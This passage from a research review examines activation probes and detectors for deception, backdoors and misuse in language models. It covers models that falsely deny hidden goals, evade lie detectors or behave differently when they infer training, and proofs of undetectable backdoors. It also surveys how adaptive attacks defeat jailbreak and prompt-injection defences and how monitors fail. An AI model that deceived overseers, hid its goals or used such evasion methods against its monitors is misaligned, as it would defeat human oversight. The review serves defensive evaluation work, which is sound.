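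The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, which a developer couldn't do in advance. The 1% false-alarm rate also applies to each step, so if errors were independent, an innocent session of 50 steps would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Several commercial models did poorly as monitors only because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat the best text monitors.

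Hollinsworth and colleagues then tried eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' project. The probe had to distinguish false denials of goals the models had from true denials of goals they didn't have. Its AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, and 63% for the worst, the model that underperformed at maths. This is a large improvement on the earlier probes. However, a much simpler measure did about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. It measured how strongly the model favoured admitting over denying when asked if it had been truthful. Much of the information was apparently available without reading hidden layers.

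Developers may have very few examples of the behaviour they fear most. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with only 1 to 10 bad examples. Adding many good examples worked better than using equal numbers of good and bad ones. For spam emails, adding 1,750 ordinary emails raised the average recall of the five best probes by about 9 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1%. For dishonest answers, adding 340 honest ones raised it by about 3 points. The extra examples slightly reduced recall on spam text messages, which the probes hadn't seen in training. Doubling the number of bad examples with synthetic ones helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but using synthetic examples to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.

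Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. A few examples can reveal a difference only if it is already prominent, as it was in the sleeper agents, where a single pair of examples was enough. An attacker who controlled training would try to remove that kind of difference.

None of these studies trained the model to evade a probe, either by including the probe's score in the training objective or by penalising a difference in activations. Some of the deception came from instructions or situations, and the rest came from training that rewarded false answers or taught the model to deny a goal. The good results therefore show that probes can separate deceptive from honest activations when the model has not been trained to hide the difference, though the bad results show that they sometimes fail even then.

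### Three sources of pressure to hide

An outside attacker who trains the model has the most opportunity to make a probe fail. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, where Tan and Shokri, and later Xia and colleagues, trained networks whose backdoors the activation detectors mostly missed. In the sleeper-agent study, Anthropic's researchers also controlled the training, but they weren't trying to beat a probe. Their 99% result therefore can't predict how well a probe would work against an attacker who was.

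A developer can create similar pressure unintentionally by using a probe's score in training to discourage lies. The model can earn a better score by becoming honest or by lying in ways the probe misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that this pressure made language models honest under some conditions and weakened detection under others. Honesty was more likely when the detector was sufficiently accurate.

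The third possibility is that a model conceals its activations by itself, with no attacker and no probe in the training objective. There is much less evidence for this. *Out of Context Obfuscation* reports that knowing facts about a monitor was not enough for models to evade a probe. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might recognise when a lie detector is being tested and lie more obviously then than in normal use. They knew of no study that had tested this directly.

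A probe can also miss a hidden goal in a way that looks like concealment, even if the model was never trained to fool the probe. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the prompt put the user on the free tier, where the model had learned to behave normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free-tier users. An auditor who tested the probe only on the free tier would have missed the goal.

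### Keeping the probe out of training

Defenders of probes can argue that most of the image work assumed a stronger adversary than a careful developer faces. Tan and Shokri's network learned to hide its backdoor because its training objective rewarded hiding it. If a developer keeps the probe's score out of training, the model may still learn to deceive users, but training doesn't directly reward it for making the activations of deceptive answers resemble those of honest ones.

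The developer also has advantages that the image defenders often lacked. They can choose the probe's layer and training data after the model is finished, and replace the probe at any time. Their position is closer to that of the defender in the 2018 backdoor detection work, who trained the network. The developer's task is arguably easier still, because Qi and colleagues' attacker designed poisoned data to defeat detectors, while no one designs ordinary training data to hide the bad behavior a model learns from it. Tests without an adversary are therefore more relevant to this developer than to someone who bought the model from a stranger.

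The argument is sound but incomplete, because training can change a model's activations even when the probe is left out of the objective. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average AUC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning that never optimised against the probes. A score below chance doesn't show that the activations had lost the information, so retraining the probes on the finished models might have restored their performance. The new training data would need to include both deceptive and honest answers. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 when rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations.

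A probe can also create selection pressure indirectly, even if its score is never part of the training objective. A developer who discards every version of a model that the probe flags, and keeps trying until one passes, is selecting for versions that the probe misses as well as for honest ones.

Keeping the probe out of training also has a drawback, since the developer loses a way to discourage lies. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to train with lie detectors because careful human checking is expensive. A developer could compromise by training with one detector and holding another back for testing. The second would remain a fair test only if training against the first didn't also weaken it, which the developer would have to check.

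None of this helps a company that downloads a finished model, because it doesn't know what the model's makers trained against.

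## What can be proved about detection

The evidence so far comes mostly from experiments with particular attacks. A theorem can cover every attack, or every detector, that satisfies its assumptions. Three papers prove such theorems about detection. None is about activation probes on language models, so their relevance depends on how well a probe fits the assumptions.

### Detecting altered images and classifying them

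*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting adversarial images is almost as hard as classifying them correctly.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance e if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every image within distance e, either gives the right label or rejects. Suppose a detector is robust at distance e on some share of images. Then someone can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on at least the same share at distance e/2. The classifier works like this:

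1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all the points within e/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and output that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose inputs are numbers on a line, with the unaltered dog at 10 and fish at 16. The detector outputs "dog" from 9 to 11 and "fish" from 15 to 17, and rejects everything else. It is robust on the dog at distance 4, because between 6 and 14 it either outputs "dog" or rejects. An attacker who can move the dog by 2 moves it to 12. The detector rejects 12, so the classifier searches from 10 to 14 for a point the detector accepts. The only such points are between 10 and 11, where the detector outputs "dog", so the classifier also outputs "dog".

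The general proof is the same. The attacker moved the input by at most e/2 and the search goes at most e/2 further, so every point in the search lies within e of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The search includes the original, which the detector accepts, so it always finds an accepted point. The argument fails for larger moves. If the attacker moved the dog to 13, the search would run from 11 to 15 and might find the fish.

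Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect two flipped bits, since two flips never turn 000 into 111, but can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer.

The search is short on a line but not over images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to 4 brightness steps in either direction, the search covers 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. An optimiser might find an accepted image much sooner, and any accepted image would have the right label. But the optimiser isn't guaranteed to find one with an ordinary neural network.

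### A plausibility check for detectors

Even a classifier too slow to run can help us judge claims about detectors. It needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data currently limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. If a detector's results imply a slow classifier far more robust than any known one, either the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or a better attack would beat the detector.

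Tramèr calculates the implied accuracy by subtracting the detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one detector from 2021, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR, for attacks with a total distortion of up to 4. That implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against distortions of up to 2. The best known classifier had 10% accuracy against distortions of that size.

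Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one known at the time. The table shows five of the 14. The implied figures are lower limits.

| Detector | Images | Implied accuracy under attack | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR | 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67% | 54% |
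| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR | 66% | 79% |

The last row is the noise test, one of the two detectors that passed. Attackers had already cut its detection rate to 0%, so passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. It probably passed because Roth and colleagues had run their own adaptive attack and reported the lower detection rate. Their static results would have implied a much higher accuracy.

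Failing the check is also limited evidence against a detector, because Tramèr treats the reported detection rates as estimates for the worst possible attack, while most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. A designer who claimed only to catch known attacks has not implied any breakthrough.

The theorem does match the results for defences with a mathematical guarantee, whose figures no later attack can lower. One such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR when each pixel could change by 4 brightness steps. The best comparable detector had 37% at 8 steps. Tramèr also proved the reverse of the theorem, that a classifier robust at e/2 yields a slow detector robust at e. The two figures are close to what both directions predict.

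A misuse probe on a language model has to flag harmful requests in any wording and let harmless ones through, whereas these detectors look for signs that someone has altered an input. The probe is therefore a classifier with two labels. Keeping it accurate when attackers reword their requests is a robust classification problem, so the hope that detection might be easier than robust classification doesn't apply to it.

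The theorem could apply to a second detector that looked for tampering with prompts, if attackers could change only a limited number of characters. But someone trying to jailbreak a model can rewrite the whole request, and there is no agreed measure of how much a request can change before it becomes a different request. Such a measure would also have to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the distance through a third. The proof depends on this property, and Tramèr points out that even the usual measure for stickers on images lacks it.

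### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain a backdoor that a company downloading the finished model could not find by any feasible inspection.

In their main example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm hands over the model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make the classifier approve an application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

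If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign messages but anyone can check the signatures. The firm adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the answer when the signature is valid. Since the bank can't forge a signature, it can't find an input on which the classifiers with and without the checker differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

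Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the network's weights. A probe on the checker's output would catch every triggered input. But the bank cannot make triggered examples to train a probe on, because that would require forging a signature, even with access to the weights. It would have to find the checker by studying the network.

Their second construction hides the backdoor from a bank that has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It works for a simple network with one hidden layer:

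answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. The firm follows the prescribed procedure except that it rigs the random numbers. It picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which changes the sign of each cosine and therefore of the answer.

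To anyone without k, the rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart is called the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. Earlier work had shown that solving it is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

A similar backdoor for a network with a more common non-linear function relies on the planted clique conjecture. A clique is a set of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) states the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique hidden in a random graph of n points if the clique is much smaller than √n.

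Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that spectral signatures and SPECTRE can't detect either of these backdoors without also solving the underlying problem. The same is true of any other efficient test of the finished network, including one that runs test inputs through it and examines the activations.

The networks are very simple, though. Their hidden weights are random, while a language model's training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the rigged numbers would still work as a backdoor after further training. The signature checker can survive further training, since they show how to build a network that ordinary training steps don't change.

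The theorems also concern tests of a model, while a probe in use reads one input at a time, and that input may contain the trigger. In the cosine network, a defender who had the same application from before and after the change could subtract one from the other to get k. The results therefore rule out a scan that can tell whether any given network is clean, unless it can break the cryptography, but they leave open the possibility of a probe that catches backdoors in use.

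Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input, which can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A firm that knew how much noise the customer would add could plant a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 matter

AI models found several weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. Some of the attacks are asymptotic, meaning they beat older methods only on enormous inputs. Such attacks can matter a great deal for a theorem about all polynomial-time tests, even though they hardly affect people who use the cryptography today.

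The result closest to the rigged network is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic shared in November. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, whose special algebraic properties make the cryptography more efficient. The algorithm exploits those properties, but CLWE rests on arbitrary lattices, which may not have them.

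According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical case for these lattices, so the assumption behind the rigged network now looks a little safer.

The signature checker is harder to undermine, because the firm can use almost any signature scheme and needs only one that is secure. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had significantly weakened one called HAWK, but a dishonest firm could choose another. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

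In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, by finding an algorithm that takes less. The backdoor theorems assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve certain problems, and the refutation doesn't provide such an algorithm. It has even less effect in practice, since the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. None of these results concerns planted cliques.

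### A game that the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose rules that are closer to a probe's situation. Their defender receives a particular input and has to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. They set this up as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs will be drawn and picks a function f from an agreed class.
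2. A random draw selects the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but can disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a 50% chance, and has to tell which. The defender sees the function's complete description.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f that answers 1 only on x* and an f* that answers 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with a different input on which it answers 0, and could only guess which function it had been given.

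If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender wins by relearning the function from a random sample of its own answers. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the inputs where the attacker changed the answer, so the relearned function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the majority answer on the input in question differs from the function's answer.

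When ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the proof limits the defender's chance of error to about 1.5%. With a VC dimension of 100,000, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. The general method also takes exponential time.

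Christiano and colleagues then limited the defender to polynomial time. Relearning and voting still works if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, but the defender loses if the class contains all polynomial-size circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This obfuscation scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker takes a function with random-looking outputs, changes its output on the trigger x*, and scrambles the result. The defender can't do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

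This theorem comes closest of these to a limit on activation probes, because it covers every efficient way of examining a circuit's internals on a given input. However, the attacker's circuit only computes random-looking answers. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it, though they find it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. It is also unclear whether the weaknesses disclosed on 5 December affect the assumptions behind obfuscation, because the two companies haven't named the schemes.

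### Looking at how the answer came about

Christiano and colleagues found that a defender can protect one natural class of models, decision trees, with very little computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If inputs are uniformly random, one in 2ᵏ reaches a given end point k questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a deep end point in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender counts the questions asked about the input and raises an alarm if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 end points, at most about 0.1% of random inputs get 20 questions or more, so false alarms are rare.

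They call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer on one input, without relearning anything. An activation probe does something similar, so the result is mildly encouraging. But they also show how such a defence can miss a backdoor. In their example, two logical formulas disagree on only one input, the trigger. Checking whether any step of the altered formula receives an unusual combination of values would not catch the trigger, because on random inputs every step receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the backdoor obvious, because one part is then true almost only when the trigger is present. A probe that checks units one by one could miss a backdoor in the same way.

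A defender may not need to detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan in which the defender replaces the suspect answer with one that is accurate on average. The efficient methods in that work cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, which excludes language models.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly when it detects no signs of training. They note that the comparison is flawed because the bad behaviour in deceptive alignment arises from the network's design and training data, not from a randomly drawn trigger. They also distrust defences that relearn the function, because a similar learning process produced the deception. A defence that detects when the model infers it is in training might work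 better against deceptive alignment, but they had few mechanistic defences to build on.

They think a developer has one advantage because it can examine the whole training process as well as the finished model. In their proof, the defender could easily find the trigger if given the secret key that the attacker used to build the circuit. They call for versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was made.

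## Which evaluation rules carry over to language-model probes

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study by advising anyone who proposes a detector to test it against strong attacks, including attacks by someone who knows how it works. They also recommended reporting both error rates, using more than one data set, and releasing the code. Most of the papers they had examined did none of this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded the advice into a long guide with a checklist. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added lessons from their attacks on thirteen defences.

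The 2019 guide warns readers not to follow its checklist blindly. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not pass them all. Each item is there because it would have exposed a mistake in some published test, so it matters for language-model probes only if people testing them could make the same mistake.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two of the twelve, a benchmark's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The defences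 ranged from added instructions to retrained models, so these figures don't predict how well a probe would do. However, attackers have also evaded activation probes on language models by optimising against them.

### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, check whether the detector's score fell, and keep adjusting in whichever direction lowers it. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and replacing one word can change a score unpredictably, so the optimisers that broke image detectors work much less well on text. Nasr and colleagues describe the automated attacks of 2025 as slow, expensive and regularly outdone by skilled people. A failed attack on a probe is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on an image detector.

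Image attackers also had to keep the picture looking the same, so researchers could measure a detector's strength by how much an attacker had to distort the image to evade it. Chatbot users can write anything, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the lack of such a limit makes defences harder to compare. A successful attack is also harder to define, because a wrong label is easy to check but people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers usually leave that decision to another language model, known as a judge.

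On the other hand, the attacker has to get something useful from the language model. A disguised request fails if the model misunderstands it or answers it badly, whereas an altered photograph succeeds as soon as the network mislabels it. This may help the defender. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) list it as an argument against their own position in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, which mostly stresses how hard language models are to test. A text classifier can look for harmful meaning, which the attacker can't simply remove, instead of the tiny, meaningless changes that early image detectors looked for. A probe has the same advantage if it responds to meaning, though a good score on recorded attacks doesn't prove that it does.

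A chatbot's provider can also hide the probe's score, limit queries and close the accounts of users who set off alarms. In most of the image studies, by contrast, the attacker had a private copy of the whole system and unlimited time.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, either no experiment can contradict the claim that a defence works, or almost any experiment can. Tan and Shokri's attack on spectral signatures shows how this can cause confusion, because it succeeded in a setting that the method's designers had ruled out. Under the 2019 guide, attackers as well as defenders should keep to the stated threat model.

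For language models, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may have the model's parameters and activations, only the scores of its possible outputs, or only the text it returns. An attacker's access to a probe can differ from their access to the model. Someone who downloads an open model can study its activations without seeing the probe that a company runs on it. Testers should also state how many queries and accounts the attacker has, whether the attacker can tell a blocked answer from an ordinary refusal, and whether success means one harmful answer or a strategy that works on most questions.

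Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, which they call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out from queries. For example, a defence may keep secret the new random numbers it draws for each input, but not a fixed random vector it adds to every output, because an attacker could find that vector by subtraction.

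It is unclear whether an evaluation should treat a probe's weights as secret. The provider can train a new probe with little compute, but if it uses the same layer and data, the same attacks may work on it, as attacks on one detector network from 2017 usually worked on another. The attacker can also learn something from every refusal. A provider could measure how much protection secret weights give by training several probes, attacking one, and trying the successful attacks on the others.

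A company can publish its threat model by describing what the testers had, such as ten accounts, 300 queries per task and no access to scores. If it worries about helping attackers, it can keep the probe's layer, threshold and weights private.

### Testing the whole system

Carlini and Wagner defeated blurring, which had looked like a good defence against adversarial images, by including the blur in their attack. Tramèr and colleagues similarly advise attacking the complete defence, or something as close to it as possible, including any preprocessing of the input.

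For a chatbot, the complete defence includes the model's own refusals, the probe, any second classifier and the software that connects them. Testing only the probe can overstate the system's security, because it misses bugs in the surrounding software like those Anthropic found in its own. It can also understate the system's security, because the model would refuse some of the inputs that fool the probe.

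A test of the whole system can miss a bad probe, however. If the model refuses nearly every attack, a probe that catches nothing will appear to work, and the weakness will show only when a later version of the model refuses less. The 2019 guide recommends also attacking versions of a defence with some or all of its components removed, which could expose the problem. A provider could repeat the attacks with the probe switched off, then with the probe attached to a version of the model without safety training. These tests help explain the result, but only testing the complete system shows what help a user can get from it.

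### Whether the objective tracks success

The dropout detector and the noise test both survived an adaptive attack because the attackers had chosen a poor objective. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found that many designers had used inconsistent objectives, so their attacks could have failed even with a perfect optimiser. Athalye and colleagues had earlier identified a different problem, which they named obfuscated gradients, where the objective may be fine but the defence gives the optimiser no useful gradient.

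Attacks on language models often optimise a substitute for harm, such as the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help, but the rest of the answer may still be useless. The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful can also be wrong. Rando and colleagues report that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, which exaggerates the attacker's success. An attack may also fool the judge along with the target model, so a successful attack is counted as a failure. A defence that contains a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly whether or not it works.

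A probe can have this last problem without containing a judge, because its training labels often come from a language model. If the same model judges the test, it will tend to miss the kinds of harm that its labels trained the probe to miss. Suppose 50 attacks get harmful answers past the probe, and the judge labels only 30 of those answers harmful. The test will count 30 successes, and the missing 20 may be the ones the developer most needs to see. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their successful attacks weren't exploiting the scoring. That catches attacks wrongly counted as successes, but to find the missed successes, people also have to read some of the answers that the judge labelled harmless.

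Image researchers could check an attack by letting it change a picture without limit. The attack should then always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so an attack that still fails must contain a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because even unrestricted automated attacks often failed without considerable human work.

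Testers can check an attack by trying it on a target with a known weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences that are already broken or that the testers have broken on purpose. Schwinn and colleagues suggest a model trained to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input, so the testers know that a successful attack exists. For a probe, the testers could leave one kind of harmful request out of the training data and see whether the attacker finds the gap.

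Testing the attacker on a monitor with a deliberate gap would have helped Kramár and colleagues, whose attacking model did no better with feedback from the monitor than without it. If the model had also missed the deliberate gap, they would have known it was too weak for the test. Finding the gap wouldn't prove that an attacker is strong enough, because a deliberate gap may be easier to find than a natural one.

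### A fixed, low false positive rate

Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or entirely useless. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and never raises a false alarm is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but flags 80% of harmless inputs. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

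Attacks on a chatbot are usually so rare that at a false positive rate of 1%, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. A probe therefore needs a stricter limit, and showing that it meets one takes a lot of data. Alfano and colleagues found that three language models, at the stricter of two settings, flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate was still 0.12%. By the same calculation, lowering that upper end to 0.01% would take about 38,000 sessions with no flags.

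The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs are tested. At the same threshold, the Iris probe flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions and 2.00% of harmless requests about cybersecurity, more than twenty times the rate. Alfano and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and reported both results. Setting a new threshold for each data set would have hidden the difference.

A strict limit on false positives makes little sense for a probe that only passes suspicious cases to a second classifier, as Anthropic's does, because it would make the probe miss more attacks. The limit should apply to whatever interrupts the user. Second checks take extra compute, so developers should separately report the share of traffic that needs them.

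### Testing again after a change

Hosseini and colleagues repaired the noise test so that it caught most of the old attacks, but it caught almost none of the new ones. The 2019 guide warns against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that was the strongest attack available, because the defence is tuned to that attack.

A chatbot changes much more often than a published image classifier. Retraining the language model changes its activations, so the probe may need retraining too. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update their models without announcing it, often to block a newly reported attack, so outsiders can't tell whether an earlier result still holds. Researchers should therefore report the versions of the model and probe, the threshold and the date with each result.

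Repeating a full red-teaming exercise like Anthropic's after every change would be very expensive, but how much testing is needed depends on the change. If a developer only raises the probe's threshold, every input that got past it before still will, so the old attack success rate is a lower limit on the new one. If the developer lowers the threshold, some old attacks will stop working, and only a new search can show whether others replace them. Replaying the old attacks after every update takes little work and can reveal that the system has become worse, though it can't show that a repair works. A new model or probe needs to be tested with a new adaptive attack.

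### Monitors that work together

Multiplying the separately measured miss rates of a probe and a text classifier gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. An attacker who optimises against both can look for inputs that both miss. Combining three detectors of adversarial images, for example, only moderately increased the distortion an attacker needed.

Carlini and colleagues ask designers who combine several components in a defence to explain why the components are useful together. Tramèr and colleagues found that beating one or two components was often enough to defeat a complicated defence. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained against a weak attack.

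There is some reason to expect more from combining a probe with a text classifier. They use different inputs, and Anthropic's data suggest that they make partly different mistakes. But an attacker can optimise against both without seeing either score. A useful answer means that the attempt got past every monitor, so each success or failure gives feedback on the combination.

### Success against effort

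The 2019 guide recommends plotting attack success against distortion. For text, the horizontal axis can be queries, hours, money or accounts. Alfano and colleagues plotted success against queries for Reflection AI's model without the probe. Their attacking agent succeeded on half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each, while the older PAIR method needed 131 queries to reach half. Both success rates were higher at 256 queries, so a single reported rate would have depended heavily on when the testers stopped.

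*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers for confusing success in one attempt with succeeding at least once in many attempts. The difference can be large, because an attacker who can try many times needs only one success.

They also show how noisy these measurements can be. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and many test sets have only 100 to 500 prompts. Software details also affect the results. The same attack on the same small model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time under several reasonable setups, but only 47% of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A difference of a few percentage points between two probes tested by different groups is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

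Image researchers check whether an attack ran long enough by doubling the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, the original run was too short. The same check works for attacks on language-model probes if the number of queries is doubled, although success can also level off because the attacker has run out of ideas.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, because only the attacker's limited budget protects it. That is fair, but a provider may still want to know whether an attack takes an afternoon or a year. A curve of attack success against the amount of computing used is more informative than a verdict of secure or insecure, and readers can look further along it as computing gets cheaper.

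### Outside testers and repeatable tests

Designers have good reasons to stop attacking their defence once it seems to work. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Outsiders often have to rebuild a defence before they can test it, as Carlini and Wagner did for seven of the ten detectors. Researchers who examined a group of image defences in 2018 spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

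Releasing code often isn't enough to let others run a defence. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on image defences with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could get the code from only 46 to run. The usual problems were outdated software and missing instructions. The 2019 guide recommends releasing the trained model as well as the code, and a single command that runs the complete defence on one input.

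A company can't reasonably publish its best language model, a working probe and a collection of successful attacks, but it can let selected outsiders test the real system and separately release the same probe design on an open model. Schwinn and colleagues propose giving researchers special access to model versions that are guaranteed to stay unchanged for a set period. Outsiders could then repeat each other's tests without the company releasing the probe.

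Schwinn and colleagues also predicted in February 2025 that outsiders would break fewer language-model defences than they had image defences, because the work is expensive and many researchers lack the money or incentive. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences eight months later, but their team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The prediction may still be right for researchers without such support. Companies that want credible outside tests may have to pay for them without controlling the results.

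### Worst-case or realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about how much the attacker in these tests should know. Those who favour full knowledge argue that departing employees or leaked files can reveal a defence, and that attacks developed on a copy often work on the original. Ordinary testing can also miss rare faults that an attacker can search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. They say there is "no justification" for testing against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

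Results from image classifiers suggest that secrecy offers limited protection. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) attacked nine defences without access to their parameters. Their adaptive attacker sent part of the training data to the defended classifier, recorded its answers, trained a substitute classifier on them, and designed attacks against the substitute. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. The nine included the noise test and others that attackers with full knowledge had already broken, so hiding the parameters generally didn't make a weak defence effective.

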